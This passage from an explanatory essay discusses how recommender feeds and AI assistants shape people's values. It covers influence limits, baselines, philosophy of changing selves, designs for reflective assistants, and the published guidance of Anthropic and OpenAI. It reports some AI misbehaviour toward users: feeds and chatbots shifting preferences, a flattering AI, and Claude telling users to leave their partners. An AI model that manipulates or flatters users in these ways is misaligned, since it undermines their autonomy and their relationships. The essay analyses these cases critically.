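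The total limit counts the same gap again every month. If a feed left the violinist permanently one point keener on pottery, it would exceed a budget of B = 50 in the fifty-first month. Unless designers adjust B to the length of time they plan for, the rule will eventually forbid every lasting effect.

A more serious problem is that the formula compares averages. Suppose a feed had an even chance of leaving her interest in pottery at twice the baseline or at zero. Her expected interest would equal the baseline, so the measured influence would be zero, even though the feed was certain to change her interest greatly. Carroll and colleagues' strict rule would detect this influence because it compares the probability of each course her interest could take.

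The budget also doesn't distinguish between methods of influence. A ten-point gain uses the same amount of it whether the system lies about pottery or shows her a good teacher. *Constructive Alignment* therefore adds other constraints. One requires that the system not make the beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. Another requires that she endorse the outcome at the end, but this has the familiar weakness that the system may have changed the person endorsing it. The proposal is a mathematical sketch that leaves the limits, the distance measure and the baseline for others to choose.

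### No untouched starting point

Most of these methods need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. Researchers who study the influence of social media have compared feeds with a chronological feed, another company's recommender, random items, and no platform at all. Suppose the violinist's feed moved her towards pottery, and a rival's feed would have moved her twice as far. Her feed then counts as moving her towards pottery if the baseline is no platform, but away from it if the baseline is the rival's feed. A company that could choose its own baseline would have a reason to pick one that made its feed look good.

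A baseline of no intervention is a poor standard for teaching, because a teacher is supposed to get pupils to care about things they would otherwise have ignored. *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing an AI tutor with a human one. This is better, but an AI tutor that inspired unusual devotion to mathematics would still use up the influence budget, just as one that put the pupil off the subject would. The paper also accepts that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when someone's existing course involves addiction or violence. Designers then have to decide what would count as an improvement, even though the baseline was meant to make that judgement unnecessary.

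People who have used feeds for years have no baseline that the feeds haven't already affected. If we began measuring the violinist today, her initial preferences would already include the love of pottery, and a system that kept those preferences the same would seem to have no influence at all. Turning the feed off would not return her preferences to their earlier course either. In the experiment on X, people who stopped using the algorithmic feed kept following much the same accounts. For someone who has had a feed since childhood, it is hard to say what "without the system" would mean.

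A company could at least give a randomly chosen group of new users the baseline feed and compare their preferences with everyone else's. This would show the average effect of its recommender from that point on. It would not show what any one person would have wanted with the baseline feed, and it would miss effects that cancel out across the group, unless the company also compared how widely preferences varied.

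### Whether such limits freeze people

Another objection is that limits on influence would hold people to values they ought to outgrow. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) examines this risk with a mathematical model of people who each have a personal AI assistant. Each user learns from her circumstances, which keep changing, and is also influenced by her assistant. The assistant updates its model of her values as she changes, but the model always lags behind her, and the assistant's influence pulls her towards it.

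If we leave out chance and the influence of friends, their equations imply that she ends up behind her circumstances by

(v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Here v is how fast circumstances change, w is how quickly she learns from them, α is how strongly the assistant pulls her, and λ is how quickly it updates its model of her. If v is 1 and w is 0.5, she would be 2 units behind without an assistant. With an assistant whose α is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, she is 6 units behind. Raising λ to 0.8 reduces this to 2.5. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as their users change. They also describe a "trust trap", in which a person keeps relying on an assistant because it agrees with her, while both lose touch with the world.

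The model assumes that circumstances determine a best set of values, so someone who rightly resisted a cruel new norm would count as lagging. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such resistance can be morally necessary. The assistant in the model also only pulls people towards their own past values, so the model can't represent a feed that benefits from moving them towards new ones. The model gives good reason not to hold people to an old record of their values, but it doesn't establish that an assistant which adapts quickly is safe.

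The objection therefore counts most against penalising departures from someone's initial preferences. A moving baseline allows any change that would have happened anyway, and a budget allows some further change. These limits still restrict change that depends on the system's help, which may be the change some people most need.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew offers a way to give future values some say without handing them the whole decision. He had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, partly because he expected that becoming a parent would change what he valued. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a draft of his 2019 book, asks which values should guide such a choice. His answer is to combine them all in a weighted average:

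U(option) = w₁U₁(option) + w₂U₂(option) + …

Each U is the value that one past, present or future self gives the option, and the weights add up to 1. In a later blog post, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew compares a person to a corporate body made up of selves with different values.

One of his examples is Aneri, who must choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She values conformity only a little more than self-direction, and police work leaves so little room for self-direction that it would frustrate her as she is now. But the job would probably lead her to value conformity more, and then it would suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conservation is worth 8 to her both now and later, because that job wouldn't change her, while police work is worth 3 to her now and would be worth 9 later. If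 her present and future selves count equally, police work averages 6 and she should choose conservation. She should join the police only if her present self gets less than a sixth of the weight.

The weights matter just as much for an AI system. If the original Bob has less than 45 per cent of the weight and the converted Bob has the rest, a step with conspiracy theories scores higher than leaving him alone, which scores 10 points. Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's approach is a significant advance, but they warn that a person who reconsiders the weights at every decision may make inconsistent plans. They also note that Pettigrew is mainly concerned with people making their own choices. An AI system that can change what a person will want could create future selves whose preferences outweigh those of the present one.

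Pettigrew has since addressed cases where someone else does the influencing. A *nudge* steers people's choices without restricting them. A common test for a nudge is whether the people nudged approve of it afterwards, but L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had pointed out that they may approve only because the nudge changed their values. Pettigrew's alternative, as Carroll and colleagues describe it, requires the person to approve both before and after the nudge, each time taking the values of her other selves into account.

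This is less strict than requiring every version of a person to prefer the outcome by its own values alone, and it could distinguish two cases with identical scores. The tired Diana might approve of being nudged because she gives her energetic self a lot of weight, while the original Bob would probably give a conspiracy theorist almost none. But someone has to ask them before the influence begins, and it is too late to do that for the violinist, whose preferences the feed has already changed.

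## Helping people find out what they value for themselves

If a system helped the violinist work out for herself what she cares about, its designers wouldn't have to decide which version of her to serve. That is the attraction of treating values as something people must discover for themselves, with AI's help.

### A model from psychotherapy

In their study of disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues propose that developers train assistants to help people find out what they value for themselves, rather than to hold a fixed set of good values and pass them on. Their model is the approach that the American psychologist Carl Rogers described in *On Becoming a Person* (1961). Rogers thought that people often adopt others' values to win approval, and so lose touch with what matters to them. In his approach, the therapist listens closely and accepts clients without telling them what to do, so that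 they recover the ability to sense what matters and act on it.

When Sharma and colleagues tested how training scores a chatbot's answers, they looked at replies to users who asked for a value judgement. They counted a direct answer as disempowering, but not a refusal, a reply that pointed the user back to her own values, or one that asked whether she wanted the AI to judge for her. They also suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time, as people in a relationship do, and remember users' values so they are less likely to distort them. They have not tested either idea.

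Under this proposal, people can still rely on AI for many tasks. Someone who navigates by GPS may never learn to steer by the stars, but Sharma and colleagues don't think this disempowers her, because she can still judge where she wants to go. They are concerned with the skills people need to see their situation accurately, evaluate it and act on what they value.

A helper who only listens can still become hard to give up. In conversations where users seemed attached to Claude, the most common role they gave it was substitute therapist. Rogers's clients met with a person for about an hour a week, but a chatbot is available all night.

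### Coming to value something new

People sometimes discover a value they already hold, as with Brown's lawyer who would rather paint. But they also come to value new things, and a helper needs some account of how that happens. Questioning the violinist at twenty, for example, could not have revealed a love of pottery, because she didn't have one yet.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) defends "experiments of living". Mill argued that because people differ, and nobody knows in advance which ways of life will suit whom, people should be free to try different ones and let others learn from the results. He also thought that people exercise abilities such as judgement and self-control when they choose, and that these abilities weaken without use. He granted that someone who let others choose his plan of life might end up on a good path, but thought that such a person would be less of a human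 being for it.

A helper that followed Mill would make it easier to experiment. It could find the violinist a beginners' class, suggest that she rent a wheel before buying one, and keep a note of what she said after each lesson. It would also avoid giving everyone the same suggestions. Sharma and colleagues cite two studies in which help from AI made people's work more alike, and if millions of people consulted one adviser about how to live, they might collectively try fewer ways of living. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, adds in Mill's spirit that people give up a bad value more decisively if they have lived by it and been disappointed than if they rejected it without trying it. That is plausible, but some experiments can do serious harm if they go wrong.

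Mill's argument works best when the person can judge the result by standards she already has. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices where she can't. Paul imagines that you are offered the chance to become a vampire. Your friends who accepted all say they love it, but they are vampires now, and you can't know what it is like without becoming one. Her main real example is having a first child, which teaches parents something they could not have learned otherwise and may also change what they care about. You therefore can't choose by working out how good each outcome would be for you, as you would in Jeffrey's model of utility. Paul suggests asking instead whether you want to find out what that life is like and who you would become.

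An AI adviser might know how satisfied a million parents say they are. This is useful evidence, and some of Paul's critics think it is enough to base the choice on. But the parents, like the converted Bob, give their answers after the change, so their satisfaction doesn't settle whether a childless woman should want what they have. The adviser should give her the figures and be candid about this limit. Few choices are this extreme. The violinist, for example, can learn most of what she needs to know about pottery from eight lessons.

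In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard objects to treating such changes as the result of a single decision. People usually work their way into a new value over months or years. A student may take a music class because she suspects there is something in classical music that she can't yet hear. Her present values can't fully justify the class, because she is taking it to acquire a better one. Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic". In a passage Lang quotes, such a reason has a "proximate face that speaks to the person she is now" and another that only the student's later self will see fully. She needs teachers and encouragement, but nobody can implant the love of music in her.

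This is a problem for the Rogerian assistant. If it asked the student in her second month whether the class reflected her values, she might truthfully say no and quit. The violinist was bad at pottery for two months, and an assistant that kept directing her back to what she already cared about would have sent her back to rehearsal. Helping someone aspire sometimes means supporting a value she cannot yet explain, but a manipulator would claim to be doing the same. The difference has to be whether she set out towards the value herself and can still stop, much as in Ammann's test of legitimate change.

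### Assistants that ask questions

Several research groups have built assistants that ask questions or comment on a user's reasoning instead of telling the user what to decide. Rahman and colleagues list some, including Reflecti-Mate, which asks people about personal decisions, and ExtendAI, which comments on reasons the user has written down. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared ExtendAI with an AI that recommended investments. ExtendAI fitted better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better decisions, but the recommendations took less effort to use and gave people more new ideas.

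In an earlier experiment by Danry and colleagues, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), 204 people judged whether arguments about divisive subjects were logically sound. They were better at spotting bad arguments when an AI turned its explanation into a question than when it explained the flaw, even though the explanations were always correct.

These results are encouraging for using questions, but both studies used tasks with answers that can be checked, because an argument is either valid or not and investments can be compared by what they earn. There may be no such answer when people are trying to find out what they value, so we can't tell from either study whether questions help with that.

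The Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit research group, has tried to elicit people's values directly, using a method that Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* A chatbot asks a person how an AI should respond in a difficult case, such as a request for advice about abortion, and then asks why. Suppose a woman says the AI should tell a frightened girl to talk to her mother. The chatbot would ask the woman what she would pay attention to in such a talk, and the conversation might lead to an answer such as whether the girl feels safe enough to be honest. The chatbot writes this up as a short "values card", which the woman can correct. Other participants then judge whether someone who moved from one card's value to another's would have become wiser about that kind of case, and their judgements form a map of values.

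In a trial with 500 Americans, 89.1 per cent felt the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the final map was fair, even if others had not judged their value the wisest. Those figures are high, given that the three questions were deliberately divisive. But feeling well represented is weak evidence that the card was accurate. A fluent summary might make someone's view sound better than it was, and she might adopt the improved version without noticing. A stronger test would be to interview the same people again some weeks later with a different chatbot and see whether the cards matched.

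Questions also influence people. The chatbots that briefly shifted people's value priorities in Rahman and colleagues' experiment were told not to recommend anything. Earlier research cited by Rahman and colleagues found that just asking people to reflect on their values can shift those values. Participants' opinions of their chatbot did not predict how much their priorities shifted, so a user can't rely on her impression of the assistant to tell whether it is leading her. Lang doubts that even a purely Socratic AI could be open to every value, because something has to determine which questions it asks.

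This objection seems right, but it applies to friends and therapists too. Designers can reduce the influence even if they can't remove it. ExtendAI has users write down their reasons before it comments. This should help, because the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed tended to build on the assistant's suggestions before working out their own views. A company could also give the same dilemma to thousands of simulated or paid users and check whether its assistant's questions usually push them in the same direction.

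### Feeds that follow a stated aim

Platforms could also ask people what they want from their feeds. Most offer only buttons for rejecting what they have already shown, and these have worked badly. Ricks and McCrosky tested YouTube's buttons in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), a study for the Mozilla Foundation that used data from more than 20,000 volunteers. The button for blocking a channel prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations. The "dislike" button prevented 12 per cent and "not interested" 11 per cent.

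In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users which posts they wanted to see and compared their answers with the posts that the platform's algorithm had chosen. A feed ranked by the users' answers would have contained less anger and less hostility towards political opponents, but it might also have shown fewer posts from the other side.

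Bonsai, a system that El Malki and colleagues described in 2025, goes further and lets people write in ordinary language what a feed is for. Fifteen users of the social network Bluesky tried it over several weeks. They found new material and filtered out posts they didn't want, but using Bonsai took more effort than they were used to. That may be the main obstacle to such feeds, since people seldom want to explain what a feed is for when they open an app.

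By the end of the year, the violinist would have asked for more pottery, so the best time to ask her what she wanted was at the start. A few months later, the feed could have reminded her that she had come for the concerts and asked whether she still wanted them.

### The current self and the self one hopes to become

A personalised adviser would keep track of what its user values and help her live by it. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on everyone's combined ratings produces a model for an average user who may not exist. She reports that personalised models do 15 to 30 per cent better on a standard benchmark. The benchmark uses tasks such as predicting which title a person would give a paper, so it measures how well a model imitates a user rather than how well it helps her live as she would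 like. Gârbacea lists manipulation and value lock-in among the risks of personalisation, and proposes limiting it with safety rules that apply to everyone.

Lang describes how such an adviser might work. It would build two models of the user from interviews and perhaps records of her behaviour, one of her as she is and one of the person she hopes to be. Its advice would aim to narrow the gap between them. If she asked whether to eat meat served by a generous host she was staying with, the answer would depend on whether she hoped to become a strict vegetarian or just someone who thinks about what she eats.

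What Lang calls the Anchoring Problem arises when she rejects the adviser's account of her hopes. If the adviser holds her to what she said before, which Lang calls dropping anchor, it may stop her from changing. But it may help her make excuses if it accepts whatever she says now, which he calls chasing the horizon. For example, the violinist might have told such an adviser that she hoped to play chamber music well, and it might now be reminding her to practise.

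| Her reply | Likely explanation | What Lang's adviser would do |
|---|---|---|
| She never cared about chamber music | It misunderstood her | Correct its model of her |
| She used to care, but no longer does | Her values have changed | Update its model |
| Either of these, but she is really making excuses for not practising | Weakness of will, or a failure to know her own mind | Question her before changing anything |

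The last case can sound exactly like the others, but Lang uses Callard's work to tell them apart. Some conflicts are only about time or money. A visitor with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but she can consistently love both, and an adviser can help her weigh them. Other conflicts are between what a person values and what still attracts her. A committed vegetarian thinks, on reflection, that the taste of meat shouldn't count at all against the animal's life, but she is still drawn to it and sometimes gives in.

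In such conflicts, Lang's adviser would support the user's considered view by default while letting her challenge it. The default can't be absolute. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. An adviser that always supported Huck's considered view would have told him to overcome his reluctance and turn Jim in.

Lang therefore wants the adviser and user to exchange reasons. The user would have to defend her claim that she now holds a new value, but not the value itself. The adviser would ask for more explanation if the change were large, sudden and hard to account for, and would have to give its reasons for questioning her claim. If the evidence stayed unclear, it would leave its model of her unchanged and wait.

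Questioning abrupt changes is sensible when someone suddenly announces that she has given up music, but it is much less suited to gradual influence by a feed. The violinist's interest shifted a little each week, and each step would have seemed minor and easy to explain, so an adviser that questioned only abrupt changes would have accepted them all. To notice the shift, it would need to compare her current interests with those of a year ago as well as last week.

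Lang also suggests that a feeling of self-betrayal is some evidence of weakness of will. But Watson's example of someone brought up to condemn divorce shows that guilt can outlast the belief that produced it. An adviser that took her guilt as a sign of her true values would favor what she was taught over what she now believes. Lang warns that a user may accept a false claim about herself because the adviser seems to know her well, and then change to fit it. By default, he would have advisers keep to factual statements in neutral wording. His proposal is only a design, and he leaves open how it would serve people who have little insight into themselves or little patience for long discussions.

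### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The two companies have published long descriptions of how they want their chatbots to behave, and both descriptions now address users' autonomy. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that they want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to encourage independent thinking. They judge a user's reliance on Claude by whether the user would endorse it on reflection. They also treat influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation. This test resembles Christman's question about learning a desire's history, except that Claude, as the influencer, has to ask it.

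OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI said that under an earlier version, models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". In October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values, including human agency, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which requires more of a model than not steering them.

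The new text also covers the gap between what a user asks for and what she would want on reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help her think it over, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. OpenAI thus rejects, at least for its chatbots, the step in Yudkowsky's proposal where an AI acts on what a wiser version of us would want.

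Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, notes that OpenAI still works mainly through principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character. He complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases. The angry email may be one of these easy examples, because hardly anyone would object to a warning. A harder case is a user who has spent two months asking Claude to script every message to his girlfriend and is pleased with the results. Anthropic's test of reflective endorsement applies to him, but Claude would have to guess what he would think on reflection, and its scripts may already have changed what he would think.

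Anthropic accepts that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

The outside evidence predates both documents. Sturgeon and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench*, a set of tests for whether assistants support users' agency, for example by leaving important decisions to them. They found low to moderate support, with large differences between companies. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. The conversations in which Claude told users to leave their partners took place in December 2025, a month before Anthropic published the constitution. They show how far a model could fall short of this standard, but researchers would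 have to repeat the study to learn whether the new guidance made a difference.

### When people want an answer

Many people would rather be told what to do than get help discovering their values. Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings for disempowering conversations may reflect a robust human desire to defer. A rule against giving verdicts would frustrate these users, and some would switch to a chatbot without that rule.

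Asking people what they value could also be cruel. Some of the users in that study consulted Claude before almost every action, and asked whether to shower or eat first. One said that she couldn't make a decision and just cried. Answering her with a question about her values wouldn't help. Sharma and colleagues say that in an acute crisis a person's safety should come first, and that an assistant could do harm by trying to empower the person instead.

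Withholding an opinion can be paternalistic even when nobody is in crisis. A woman who describes her partner's behaviour and asks whether it is normal may need to hear that it is dangerous. If the assistant has good reason to think so but only asks "How does that make you feel?", it is deciding for her that she can't handle an answer. Agreeing with her doesn't leave her free to decide for herself either. Sharma and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which people who discussed a real conflict with a flattering AI became less willing to repair the relationship.

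The discovery proposal is more convincing if it lets the AI give opinions and forbids it only from substituting its judgement for the user's. An assistant can state the facts, say what it thinks and why, point out that it has heard only one side of the story, and leave the decision to the user. Someone who wants to defer to the assistant on a particular subject, like the divorced father with his messages, can say so and change his mind later. Allowing opinions gives up some protection, because people may follow an opinion as readily as an order. But the same is true of a doctor's opinion, and few of us would want doctors to withhold theirs.

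A deeper objection is that there may be nothing to discover. Lang cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that in some hard choices neither option is better, but they aren't exactly equal either. A person choosing between law and botany may face such a choice, and by committing to one she makes it the right choice for her. If so, questioning her wouldn't reveal which career she had valued all along.

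This makes "discovery" a misleading word, but it strengthens the case for leaving the work to the person. If her values were already settled, an AI with enough data might find them faster than she could, and there would be little reason to make her look. But if her decision helps to settle her values, a prediction can't replace it. Lang quotes the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, who objects that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". However, when a value is partly made, we lose one safeguard, because we can't check an influence by asking whether it led her to the value she really had.

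Helping people pursue their own values also means helping some of them pursue bad ones. Lang's example is a committed eugenicist. He would let companies exclude the worst values, and he expects that honest self-examination would weaken many of the other bad ones. Excluding the worst values seems necessary, but the effect he expects from self-examination is a hope, since thoughtful people have held terrible values all their lives.

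### Checks a person can make

People can take some simple steps to examine a want that software may have encouraged, without waiting for companies to build better assistants.

The easiest way to check a desire is to pause before acting on it. In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023), Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen studied an app that Riedel developed. When users open an app they have chosen to limit, one sec makes them wait a few seconds and then asks whether they still want to continue. Over six weeks, 280 users turned back 36 per cent of the time, and by the end they were trying to open those apps 37 per cent less often than in the first week. They had installed one sec because they wanted to cut down, though, and the field study had no comparison group. In a separate experiment with 500 people, the option to turn back had the largest effect, so the pause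 may work more by giving people a chance to stop than by making them think. A comparable check for a message drafted by a chatbot would be to reread it the next day before sending it, but the study didn't test how well that would work.

Going without the system for a while is a more demanding check, and there is better evidence for it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random subset of 2,743 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This group gained about an hour a day and reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations. Weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using Facebook over a fifth less than the others. So for many of them, part of the wish to use Facebook seems to have depended on using it.

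The experiment measured how much people wanted the platform, not whether they kept the tastes they had picked up there. Testing a taste would also require making the alternatives available, just as offering free violin lessons would show whether someone's lack of interest in the violin was sour grapes. People who rely on a chatbot for decisions could try a version of this by writing down their own answer before they ask, then noting how often they abandon it and why.

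The remaining check, Christman's test, is for people to learn how they came to have a preference and ask whether they still hold it. The nearest evidence is about opinions, where warning people about a biased writing assistant didn't work but rebutting particular false claims did. To test the check on tastes, researchers would have to show people how a feed had come to favour some subject and then see whether they still chose it.

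The violinist could try all of these in a month. She would turn off the personalised feed, stop discussing her evenings with the chatbot, borrow a violin, and go to both the orchestra and the pottery studio each week. If the platform let her, she would also look up when the pottery clips began and what she had been watching before. She might still prefer pottery at the end, but she would have compared it with music in person, which she never had to do during a year of watching clips. But a month is short, her fingers would be out of practice, and she would be judging the music with tastes that had already changed over the year of clips.
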